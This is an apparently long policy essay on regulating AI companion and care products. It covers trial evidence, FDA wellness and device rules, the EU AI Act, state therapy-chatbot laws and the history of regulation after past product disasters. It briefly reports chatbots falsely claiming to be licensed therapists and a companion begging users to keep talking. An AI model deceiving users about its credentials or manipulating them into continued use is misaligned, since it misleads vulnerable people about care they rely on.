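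In 2019, Lihui Pu, Moyle and colleagues pooled the randomised trials of social robots for older people. The robots appeared to help with agitation, anxiety and quality of life, but none of the pooled effects was statistically significant. The trials showed little sign of harm. On this evidence, robots like Paro are pleasant and probably do some good, though a cheaper object might do nearly as much.

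That last finding may not apply to products that talk, because Paro cannot give medical advice, ask for money or invite anyone to meet it. The evidence on talking companions for older people is much thinner, and much of it comes from the companies and agencies that promote them. In 2023 New York State's Office for the Aging, which had given ElliQ to hundreds of residents, announced a 95% reduction in loneliness. The figure was based on users' own reports, and the programme had no comparison group. People who found the device annoying may have sent it back, and those who kept it may have wanted to please the agency that gave it to them.

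The Senate Special Committee on Aging cites a survey by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, which found that the share of older adults who used AI of any kind rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Health questions were one of the main reasons they used it. The senators describe Joe Riley, a 75-year-old who relied on AI tools for medical advice and then repeatedly put off cancer treatment that his doctors had recommended. They also worry about fraud, because changes in the ageing brain seem to make people easier to confuse and deceive. A companion that an older person trusts could warn them about a scam or be used to carry one out, but none of the robot trials tested either possibility.

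### Whether the stakes are low

"Low stakes" is an accurate description of a single conversation. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 2,000 shows any sign of suicidal thoughts, and most of the adults in the experiments were not measurably harmed. But with hundreds of millions of users, a tiny average effect could still do a great deal of damage, and so could a large effect on a very small share of them.

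The net effect of companion and care AI is unknown and could be beneficial. The evidence is too weak to support either the complaint that governments have neglected a danger greater than autonomous weapons or a legislature's decision that companion products need no attention.

A teenager who is thinking of suicide, an adult who is losing touch with reality and an older person with dementia all depend heavily on what the chatbot says next, and they are among the people least able to judge it. The experiments provide little evidence about these users. Fang and colleagues studied adults with an average age of 40, and few researchers would get permission to test a companion app on suicidal teenagers.

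For loneliness, a good study would be easy to design. Researchers could recruit lonely people who do not yet use a companion, give a random half of them a free subscription, and follow everyone for a year. They would record how often each person saw friends and family as well as how lonely they felt. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16 × variance / difference²

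Loneliness scores in the trial by Fang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.77 points. Detecting a difference a tenth that size, 0.077 points, would take about 1,600 people in each group. A university could comfortably run a trial that large, and it would be trivial for a company the size of OpenAI. The groups would have to be larger if many people ignored the subscription.

Deaths are much rarer, so a study of them would have to be far bigger. If 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, the variance is about 0.0001, and a 10% change in the rate is a difference of 0.00001. The formula then gives 16 million people in each group. Only the largest AI companies have that many users, and they could not ethically expose people to a danger to measure it. But they could introduce each new safeguard to a random half of their users a few months before the rest, and let independent researchers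 compare the two groups' hospital and death records under strict privacy rules. That would measure how many deaths a safeguard prevents, the most useful fact for a regulator deciding whether to require it. The companies already test new features on random groups of users, but governments would have to cooperate to link the results to medical records.

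## How medical device law lets companion and care products through

Device law in the United States and the European Union classifies a product mainly by what its maker says it is for, so a maker can often choose which rules apply by how it describes the product. A company that wants to sell a treatment for depression generally has to show evidence that it works, but a company that sells a chatbot as a friend does not, even if many of its users are depressed and regularly tell the chatbot so.

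### How American law defines a device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers instruments, machines and similar articles that their makers intend to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or "to affect the structure or any function of the body". A kitchen thermometer can contain the same sensor as a fever thermometer, but only the fever thermometer is a medical device.

FDA regulations define intended use as the objective intent of whoever is responsible for the product's label. Officials look for that intent mostly in labels and advertising, but they may also consider the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. They could therefore argue that a companion chatbot is a device even if its maker never mentions health. The FDA does not seem to have made this argument about any companion app.

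In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed software from the definition of a device if its maker intends it "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and that use is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA can restore its authority over some other kinds of excluded software if it finds a serious danger to health, but it cannot do so for wellness software.

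The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains how the agency applies these rules. This non-binding guidance replaced the 2019 version on 6 January. It covers products that their makers intend only for general wellness and that pose a low risk to users and other people. The FDA does not plan to check whether such a product is a device or, if it is one, whether it follows the device rules.

Makers of wellness products may promise help with relaxation, stress, sleep, self-esteem or mental sharpness. They may also mention a disease if they claim only that healthy habits may reduce the risk of it or help people live well with it, and if medical opinion generally accepts the connection. One of the FDA's examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". The policy does not cover a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. The guidance does not mention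 loneliness, but loneliness is not a disease, so a maker who promises only company hardly needs the policy.

A product fails the risk test if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could be dangerous without specific controls. The FDA's examples of risky products are sunlamps, implants, lasers, electrical brain stimulation and a test that draws blood. All of them could injure the body, and none involves emotional dependence or a conversation that encourages suicide. Officials could perhaps stretch the wording about dangerous technology to cover a chatbot, but Congress's exclusion for wellness software doesn't depend on risk.

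Most of the changes in 2026 concern wearable sensors. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised device, because estimating blood pressure is closely tied to diagnosing high blood pressure. Whoop had called the feature a wellness tool, but the FDA gave more weight to what it did than to how the company described it. Within six months the agency had largely retreated from that position. Its new guidance gives a wristband that reports blood pressure as an example of a wellness product, provided the maker has validated the readings.

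*FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), by the law firm Covington & Burling, notes a few ambiguities in the new version. One could matter for chatbots. The FDA accepts software for living well with anxiety as a wellness product, but it excludes products whose labels, screens or functions refer to specific diseases or prompt users to take specific clinical action. Although the FDA probably had sensors in mind, a literal reading could mean that a chatbot stops counting as a wellness product once it tells a suicidal user to go to hospital. The FDA is unlikely to want that, but a cautious company might seek legal advice.

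### What a maker faces inside the system

Since 1976 American law has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class I devices, such as bandages, mostly have to register and follow general rules. Class II devices also have to meet special controls, such as tests or warnings required for that type of product. Class III is for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers. Devices have three main routes to market. The fees below are the standard ones for the 2025 financial year, and small companies pay less.

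| Route | Usual products | What the maker must show | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance, or 510(k) | Class II | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | About $24,000 |
| De Novo | New types of device with low or moderate risk | General and special controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective | About $162,000 |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Scientific evidence, nearly always including trials, that the device is safe and effective | About $541,000 |

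A chatbot that treats depression would probably need the De Novo route. In 2017 the FDA used that route to create a class II category for therapy software, beginning with reSET, an app for people in treatment for addiction. In 2024 the agency cleared Rejoyn, an app for adults who already take antidepressants. Both apps deliver fixed exercises. A language model that composes its own replies raises different safety questions, so its maker probably couldn't claim equivalence to either app.

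The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) lists the special controls for existing therapy software, which include a hazard analysis, software validation and well-controlled clinical trials. After launch, makers must also report deaths and serious injuries. Major changes can require another review unless the FDA has agreed to a plan for them in advance. That is a heavy burden for a chatbot company that replaces its underlying model every few months.

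On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked the committee, a panel of outside experts, about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who refuse ordinary therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members saw benefits for people in rural areas and other places with few therapists. But they wanted a clinician to examine each patient first, and they doubted that patients on a waiting list were an ideal comparison group for a trial.

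That doubt could be expensive. In the Therabot trial, depression scores fell by 3.5 points more among users than on the waiting list. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same rule of thumb as for the loneliness study means that researchers need about 33 people per group to detect a difference of 3.5:

16 × 25 / 3.5² ≈ 33

If a trial compared the chatbot with an ordinary self-help program, which also helps people somewhat, the difference might be only 1 point. The trial would then need 400 people per group.

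The committee was more comfortable with the chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. The FDA also asked about an over-the-counter version that would diagnose users itself. Members wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality trials of that version. They thought the maker might also have to show that it performed as well as a chatbot with a human involved. For children, they wanted large trials and a separate design for each age group.

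### The same chatbot sold three ways

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that remembers its users, asks about their day, and answers sadness with sympathy and a few techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy.

If a company sells a chatbot as "a friend who listens", it makes no health claim, so the chatbot is not a medical device and no federal official examines it before launch. General consumer law still applies, and some states have rules for companion chatbots.

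"Support for stress" is the kind of wellness claim the FDA expressly allows. The chatbot is still not a device, as long as the company doesn't connect the claim to treating a disease. The FTC can demand evidence for the claim, but the company needn't show that evidence to anyone before making the claim. The FDA points out that a product's wellness status does not establish that it is safe or effective, though many buyers probably assume that someone has checked.

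The chatbot becomes a medical device if the company markets it as a "treatment for depression". The company then needs trials, FDA authorisation, a quality system and a way to report injuries. If it sells the chatbot without authorisation, the FDA can ask a court to stop the sales.

A user who typed that life had lost its point might get the same reply from all three versions. The "friend" could be the most dangerous, because nobody would have had to test how it responds to such a message.

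A chatbot's own replies can also include medical claims. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, two university researchers, told the advisory committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. If a chatbot sold as a friend tells a user that it can treat depression, its maker didn't write that claim but did build the system that produced it. It seems unsettled whether the FDA could use such a reply as evidence of intended use. A company that knows about these replies and does nothing would be in a weaker position than one that tries to prevent them.

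### Woebot and the price of a health claim

Woebot shows why a company might avoid the word "treatment". Alison Darcy, a psychologist who had worked at Stanford, launched it in 2017 as a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. People wrote its replies in advance, so it could not invent advice. In a small trial that year, 70 young adults used either Woebot or an electronic book about depression for two weeks. Symptoms of depression fell more in the Woebot group. About 1.5 million people eventually used the app.

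Woebot's company also wanted to sell a treatment. In 2021 the FDA gave its program for postnatal depression "breakthrough" status, which brings faster advice and review but not permission to sell. The program never reached the market, and the company closed its app on 30 June 2025. Darcy said the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said AI was moving faster than the agency, which had not worked out how to regulate large language models.

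This was one founder's explanation, and the company had other problems, such as having to compete with ChatGPT, which could talk about anything, while its own chatbot was scripted. The FDA did not order the app to close, and Woebot could have stayed on sale as a wellness product. Even so, Woebot had run trials and restricted what its chatbot could say, and it left the market while companies that had done neither kept growing.

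Authorisation doesn't guarantee an income either. Pear Therapeutics, the maker of reSET, had three authorised products when it went bankrupt in 2023, largely because insurers were reluctant to pay for them. A company considering a health claim therefore has to decide whether to pay for authorisation without knowing if it will earn the money back.

When the committee met, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after August 2026 that the total had passed 1,500 and still included no generative AI device of any kind. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer it interviewed, said that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wanted to be the guinea pig.

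The meeting's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that it would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, but some public speakers raised them anyway. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because they often act as mental health support without evidence that they are safe. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that the distinction between wellness and treatment is unsound, since a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

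Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, disagreed. He said that well-designed products like his company's app, Ash, which supports people with stress and relationship problems, could remain low-risk under the existing guidance. Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them. These notices make the maker's intention clearer, but they don't stop someone with severe depression from relying on the app.

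The FDA's TEMPO pilot now lets selected companies sell a few digital health devices without premarket review while they collect data on real patients. The FDA (2026) announced the first participant in July. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, according to MedTech Dive. The pilot could weaken the incentive to avoid health claims, but patients would be using products before companies had to prove their benefits to the agency.

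In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change policy. One of its ideas is to test generative devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with examinations followed by supervision. The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported judging devices by how independently they act and how much harm a mistake would do. It added that "device" should not include software outside the statutory definition. If the FDA follows that advice, even excellent rules would not apply to chatbots sold as companions.

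### The same three labels in Europe

Whether the EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers a product depends on its "intended purpose", which the manufacturer sets through the product's label, instructions and advertising. Software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it to diagnose, monitor, treat or alleviate disease. The regulation's preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being.

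*AI Companions for Mental Health* (Gennari and Palmieri, 2026) traces the importance of the manufacturer's purpose to a 2012 case at the EU's Court of Justice. BioSemi was selling equipment that recorded brain activity, and a competitor argued that it needed certification as a medical device. The court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for medical use.

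The friend and the stress supporter are therefore ordinary consumer products in Europe too. The depression version would probably need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check devices. Gennari and Palmieri would put it in class III, the highest of the EU's four classes, if the maker could not exclude a risk of death. That may be too strict. Germany's list of apps that doctors can prescribe, which was at first open only to the two lowest classes, has included a depression program since 2021. But that program, like reSET, follows a fixed design.

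The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply whether or not a chatbot is a medical device. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on an amendment that postponed most duties for high-risk systems, and the two later dates in the table come from that amendment.

| Part of the AI Act | What it means for the three versions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, prohibited practices | All three must avoid harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of a user's age or disability | 2 February 2025 |
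| Article 50, transparency | All three must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Annex III, list of high-risk uses | Companionship and emotional support are not on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under other EU laws | The depression version is high-risk if a notified body has to check it | 2 August 2028 |

A regulator has to show several things to apply the ban on manipulation to a companion app, even though the ban seems written for such products. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a choice the person would not otherwise have made. The result must also be significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. A chatbot that begs a user to stay might meet every condition except the last, because ten more minutes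 of conversation is not a significant harm. Extra conversation every evening for a year could be, but it would be difficult to prove that the begging caused it.

Gennari and Palmieri see another gap. They treat companions as general-purpose AI models and note that the Act's chapter on those models does not repeat the Article 5 bans. This gap seems less serious than they suggest, because Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a model becomes part of an AI system once a company builds an app around it.

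The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured users to get compensation for harm from products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological damage. A court can presume that a defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. For companions, the directive may matter more than whether they are medical devices.

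### A companion robot for older people

A robot is harder to classify than an app because Congress excluded only wellness software from medical device law. If a company sells a robot like ElliQ to older Americans as a companion, the robot is a consumer product, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act if its battery overheats. If the company says the robot helps people relax, it is making a wellness claim. Covington explains that wellness products other than software avoid device rules only because the FDA has decided not to enforce them. The FDA could reverse that decision for robots by revising its guidance, but for apps it would need Congress to change the law.

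A company that says its robot reduces agitation in people with dementia is selling a medical device. Paro, a robotic seal, has been a class II device in the United States since 2009 because its maker presents it as therapeutic. ElliQ, a robot that holds conversations and reminds people to take their medicine, faces fewer device rules, even though it could give dangerous advice and Paro can't speak. ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, does not seem to have sought FDA authorisation for it.

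ElliQ's maker would lose the wellness exemption if the robot began to manage an illness, for example by telling its owner to change a medication dose after a high blood-pressure reading. A reminder to drink water would not affect the exemption. Many functions that would help a frail person fall between these two examples, and a company that fears regulation may leave them out.

In Europe, too, the robot's intended purpose decides whether it is a medical device. If it is not one, the General Product Safety Regulation applies. Gennari and Palmieri think that regulation suits chatbots poorly, because lawmakers wrote it with physical products in mind and a chatbot's main risks are psychological. The regulation suits robots better, at least for faults that could cause a fall or a fire.

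Parts of the AI Act fit older users well. The ban on exploiting a user's age protects the old as well as the young. Article 50 allows a company to omit the notice that users are dealing with AI when this is obvious, but it may not be obvious to someone with dementia, even if the product looks like a machine. Under the Act's preamble, providers should take such users into account.

The robot could also be high-risk for a reason that would not apply to a chatbot. The Act's high-risk list includes emotion recognition from biometric data, which would probably cover a robot that used its camera to detect sadness. Its maker will have until December 2027 to prepare, or could remove the feature.

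### State laws on AI therapy

Three American states have passed laws on therapy chatbots without waiting for the FDA. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) links the agency's choice of topic for its November meeting to growing interest among states and federal officials.

| State | In force | Main rule | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
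| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their suppliers may not sell users' personal health information | $2,500 |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not supply AI designed to provide professional mental health care, or claim that their AI can provide it | $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI conduct it | $10,000 |

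The Illinois act is closer to a ban than to the set of transparency and oversight duties that Gennari and Palmieri describe. Therapists may not let AI make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. They may use it for paperwork and, with a client's consent, for tasks such as analysing recorded sessions.

The argument for such laws is that a therapist, unlike a chatbot, can lose a licence and has a duty to act when a client is in danger. People in distress are also badly placed to judge whether a self-described therapist is competent.

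However, these laws give companies more reason to avoid medical language. Therabot has better evidence behind it than any other generative chatbot for mental health, but nobody could offer it to Illinois patients as standalone therapy. Character.AI's characters are mostly outside the act because the company does not sell therapy. Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash in Illinois and told people there that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. In September 2025, Earkick changed its chatbot's description from "your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care", though users would have noticed little difference.

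Utah's law is harder to avoid. It covers a chatbot if the supplier says it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. Careful advertising doesn't exempt a product if everything else about it suggests therapy. But the duties are light, and the law probably still wouldn't cover a chatbot that presents itself only as a friend or lover.

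### Judging products by what they do

Gennari and Palmieri would go further than Utah. They would keep intended use as a consideration but stop it from being decisive when a product clearly works as health support. Regulators would presume that a companion deserved scrutiny as a health product if it showed a combination of these signs:

- It answers distress, anxiety or talk of self-harm with tailored guidance or reassurance.
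- It holds sustained conversations that resemble counselling.
- It remembers users and adapts to them.
- Its maker can foresee that people will rely on it in place of professional care, or alongside it.
- Vulnerable people use it or are likely to.

The chatbot from the earlier example would show at least the first three signs, and probably all five, whatever the company called it, so the company could no longer avoid scrutiny by labeling it a friend.

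ChatGPT shows all five signs too. Gennari and Palmieri say they don't want every companion to become a medical device, but they don't say how many signs are enough or how strong each must be. If regulators applied the test strictly, they would have to treat the most widely used chatbot in the world as a possible medical device because some people confide in it. If they exempted general assistants, they would miss much of the use that worries them.

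Companies also value intended use because they can know their legal position before launch, when they cannot yet know how millions of people will use a product. A cautious company might respond to the functional test by making its chatbot refuse to discuss sadness, which would reduce its legal risk but leave the user with nobody to talk to. Since the FDA has not yet authorised any generative AI device, classifying companions as medical devices would, for now, come close to banning them in the United States.

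Some of these problems would be smaller if the signs triggered specific duties instead of full device regulation. A regulator could require every chatbot that shows the first sign to pass a test of how it answers suicidal users, and require clinical trials only for products that claim to treat an illness. Gennari and Palmieri's proposal allows for this, since they ask for health-related scrutiny and would apply device law only "where appropriate".

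European judges could adopt the test without new legislation if a national court referred a doubtful case to the Court of Justice. American officials have less freedom because the exclusion for wellness software is in a statute, though they can already consider a product's design when they determine its intended use.

### Approval and recall

Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, also argues that AI companions should face rules like those for drugs and devices because of their impact on health, whatever their makers intend. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion had working safeguards, did not encourage excessive use and did not displace human relationships.

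Approval comes too late for products already on sale, so Bernstein puts more weight on recalls. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a harmful companion until it was safe. She expects such orders to be rare, because makers of cars and medical devices usually recall them voluntarily when they know a regulator could force them to. Software is also easier to recall than most products, since the company can change or disable a feature remotely. To support recalls, companies would have to report injuries and changes in how people use their products. In response to complaints about the burden, she points out that companies already collect much of this information for advertising and training.

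Her brief also describes proposals to ban companions for minors as recalls, because a company could return to the market with a chatbot that no longer simulated a human relationship. The comparison is only partly right. A recall normally follows evidence of a defect in a particular product, while an age ban covers every product of a certain kind, including any that are harmless. And a company that has to remove the simulated relationship is replacing its companion more than repairing it.

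The evidence is a bigger problem. Bernstein writes that companions "demonstrably harm public health", but trials have found small, mixed or no effects, and hardly anyone has studied the users most at risk. She could reply that companies should therefore have to produce the evidence, as drug companies must. That argument is strong for new products aimed at children, but weaker for adults who already use and value a companion, since a recall would take it away before anyone knew whether it was harming them. Bernstein notes how distressed users have been when a company changed their companion's personality. She treats this as a reason to act before more people become attached, but a recall would also distress people who are already attached.

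She says that her approach doesn't require expanding the FDA's authority. This is hard to accept, because the statutory definition of a device depends on intended use. She also says that no agency has the authority to recall companions, and that the FDA, the FTC or a new agency would have to be given it. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to do that.

Federal approval could also make it harder for families to sue. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned the advisory committee that companies might use FDA authorisation to shield themselves. Makers of class III devices often can, because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks most state-law suits over a device's design or labelling. If Congress created an approval system for companions, it would have to say whether parents like Megan Garcia could still sue.

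The brief does not cover therapy chatbots or care of older people. Under Bernstein's proposal, an AI companion for teenagers could need approval before launch, while the rules for ElliQ and the chatbot sold as "support for stress" might not change.

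## What it has taken for everyday products to be regulated

American officials already have the kind of powers over drugs, medical devices and cars that Bernstein wants over companion chatbots. Congress created most of those powers after the products had killed or injured people, and many writers conclude that governments regulate ordinary products only after a visible disaster. If those writers are right, governments have treated companion chatbots much as they treated other ordinary products.

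### Four laws and the events before them

In each of the four cases below, someone had proposed federal rules well before the event that moved Congress.

| Product | Harm | Rules proposed | Event | Law | Proposal to law | Event to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide | About 105 deaths | 1933 | Poisonings, autumn 1937 | Drug law, June 1938 | 5 years | 8 months |
| Thalidomide | Over 10,000 birth defects worldwide, about 40% of them fatal | 1961 | Press reports, July 1962 | Drug amendments, October 1962 | 18 months | 3 months |
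| Cars | 1.5 million deaths, 1900 to 1964 | Mid-1950s | Spying scandal, March 1966 | Car safety act, September 1966 | About 10 years | 6 months |
| Dalkon Shield | 16 deaths in a 1976 count | 1962 | Senate hearing, January 1975 | Device amendments, May 1976 | 14 years | 16 months |

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and no law required it to. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the first shipments went out in early September, and by 11 October doctors in Tulsa had reported deaths. Many of the victims were children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) puts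 the death toll at 105.

The FDA could seize the remaining stock of Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it. Italy's data protection authority later acted against Replika on similarly indirect grounds, because the law it enforced was about data.

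A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been in Congress since 1933. FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981) describes a bitter five-year fight in which industry and advertisers attacked the first version, while women's clubs provided most of the public support for the bill. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but the bill had stalled. The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide got it moving again and led Congress to add a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

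Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women for morning sickness. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, withheld approval under a 1938 law. But the company that hoped to sell it had already supplied doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 Americans in loosely run trials. At least 207 of them were pregnant, and 17 later reported babies with deformities, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

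Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much. His bill was losing momentum when he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* recounts that he reintroduced the bill with provisions the agency had drafted, and that both houses passed it unanimously. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, points out that the bill had by then lost most of its measures to increase price competition.

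The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked, although thalidomide was an effective sedative and the problem was that it was dangerous. Kefauver's allies had passed part of a bill they wrote for another purpose, but lost the provisions on prices, which were hard to connect with birth defects.

Cars never had a disaster of this kind. About 49,000 Americans died on the roads in 1965, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), but they died a few at a time and in different places. Carmakers blamed drivers and roads. Congress had a traffic safety subcommittee in the 1950s, first chaired by Kenneth Roberts of Alabama. According to his résumé, held by the University of Alabama (2024), he sponsored the first highway safety legislation. But there were still no federal safety standards for the cars people bought.

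Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings in March 1965, and that November the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the car industry. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) reports that General Motors had hired private detectives to find something discreditable about Nader. When two men followed him into a Senate building, the committee's chief counsel told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." General Motors' president apologised at a televised hearing in March 1966. According to *Time*, a Ford vice-president suggested that carmakers police their own safety through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman. The Senate instead voted 76 to 0 for federal standards.

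When President Johnson signed the act, he said that 29 American servicemen had died in Vietnam over the Labor Day weekend, while 614 Americans had died on the highways. In the same speech, he recalled asking the Senate for prompt action ten years earlier (LBJ Library, *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety*, 1966). His figures support the claim that everyday deaths get less attention than dramatic ones. They also show that a president could use the contrast to win support for a consumer law.

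The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, could cause severe infections. About two million American women had used it before its dangers became widely known, according to the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975). A House debate record enclosed with the *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* (1976) links 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages to a device that was almost certainly the Shield. In January 1975, every witness at a Senate hearing testified that a law regulating medical devices could have prevented many of the deaths and much of the illness.

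Other medical devices had killed far more people than the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive. In 1970 a government committee led by the heart specialist Theodore Cooper searched the scientific literature and found 731 deaths from medical devices. Heart valves accounted for 512 of them and contraceptive devices for 10. The Shield may have caused more outrage because its users were healthy young women, while most people who received a heart valve were already seriously ill.

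### How much the disasters explain

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, the political scientists Carpenter and Sin (2007) write that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises. According to this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with a law. Carpenter and Sin question that account, and the history of the four laws gives good reason to doubt it. The Senate had already passed the device bill in February 1974, a year before the Dalkon Shield hearing, but the House had failed to finish work on it.

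Officials did much of the work in between. In the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010), Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief lawyer from 1971 to 1975, says that while the House delayed, the FDA set up a bureau for medical devices, listed about 8,000 products and began to classify them, without clear legal authority. In MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023), he says the aim was to "force the issue". He then spent two months rewriting the bill with two congressional lawyers and an industry representative. Hutt may exaggerate his own achievement, but the 1974 vote supports his claim that the campaign was well under way before the hearing.

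The Supreme Court added to the pressure in 1969, when it allowed the FDA to treat a laboratory disc as a drug, although the disc was used to test antibiotics and never touched a patient. After that, manufacturers who opposed a law for medical devices risked having their products regulated under the stricter law for drugs.

Daniel Carpenter gives the FDA still more credit in his book *Reputation and Power* (2010). He shows that its reviewers were already asking in the 1950s whether new drugs worked, so the 1962 law partly confirmed existing practice. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises him for documenting how officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. Supporters and critics of the agency can therefore agree that it was ready to use a disaster when one came.

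Hutt also attributes the delay in regulating medical devices to thalidomide. In 1962 President Kennedy sent Congress both a drug bill and a device bill. Congress put the device bill aside to deal with thalidomide and said it would take up devices the next year. In this case Congress delayed work on one danger to deal with another, which the surveys and document counts could not detect. But presidents kept endorsing device bills until 1969 and none came close to passing, so thalidomide can hardly explain the whole 14-year delay.

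Thalidomide affected many more babies in Britain, where companies sold it, than in the United States. A voluntary system of drug review began in Britain in 1964, but Parliament did not pass a law until 1968, and that law took effect only in 1971, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. American law changed within three months of the news. Kefauver's bill was already waiting, which seems to explain the speed better than the number of victims does.

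Congress has also regulated everyday products without a comparable disaster. In 1949 the FDA's commissioner, Paul Dunbar, told a friend in Congress that he was worried about untested chemicals in food, and the friend proposed an investigation. Two years of hearings led to laws on pesticides in 1954, food additives in 1958 and colourings in 1960. Some children had fallen ill in 1950 after eating Halloween sweets that contained an orange dye, but the harm was much smaller than that caused by the elixir. The laws came between five and eleven years after Dunbar raised his concerns.

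### Disasters that changed nothing

The table above includes only laws that passed, so it leaves out disasters that led to no law. It would look the same if Congress had responded to only 4 disasters out of 40.

Some of the missing cases come from the years just before the elixir. In 1930 a contaminated medicine called Jamaica ginger, which many people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed tens of thousands of Americans, but Congress did not respond with a new drug law. In a 1937 statement that Ballentine quotes, the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, reminded the public that dinitrophenol had killed some users and blinded others, cinchophen had destroyed livers, and radium preparations had poisoned people.

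Dinitrophenol, which doctors prescribed for weight loss, harmed patients while the drug bill was already before Congress, so a disaster and a pending bill were not always enough to bring regulation. Elixir Sulfanilamide probably had more effect because its victims died within weeks, a laboratory identified the poison almost at once, and nobody could blame a child for taking medicine. People who drank Jamaica ginger for the alcohol got less sympathy. Most of the teenagers whose families have sued chatbot companies are also sympathetic victims, but no laboratory test can show that a conversation caused a suicide.

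Fast laws have critics as well. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the laws of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and says they entrenched animal testing, although thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice. Congress had argued over the 1938 bill for five years, but it added the section on new drugs within months, so "panic" fits that section better than the whole bill. The 1962 law may also have reduced the number of new drugs. Tantibanchachai notes that the FDA approved about 46 a year before the law and about 16 a year in the decade after it. Economists still dispute how much of that fall the law caused, and some of the missing drugs may not have worked.

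### Why tobacco took so long

Smoking caused more than 20 million early deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2014, according to the Surgeon General. Yet the FDA did not gain authority over cigarettes until June 2009.

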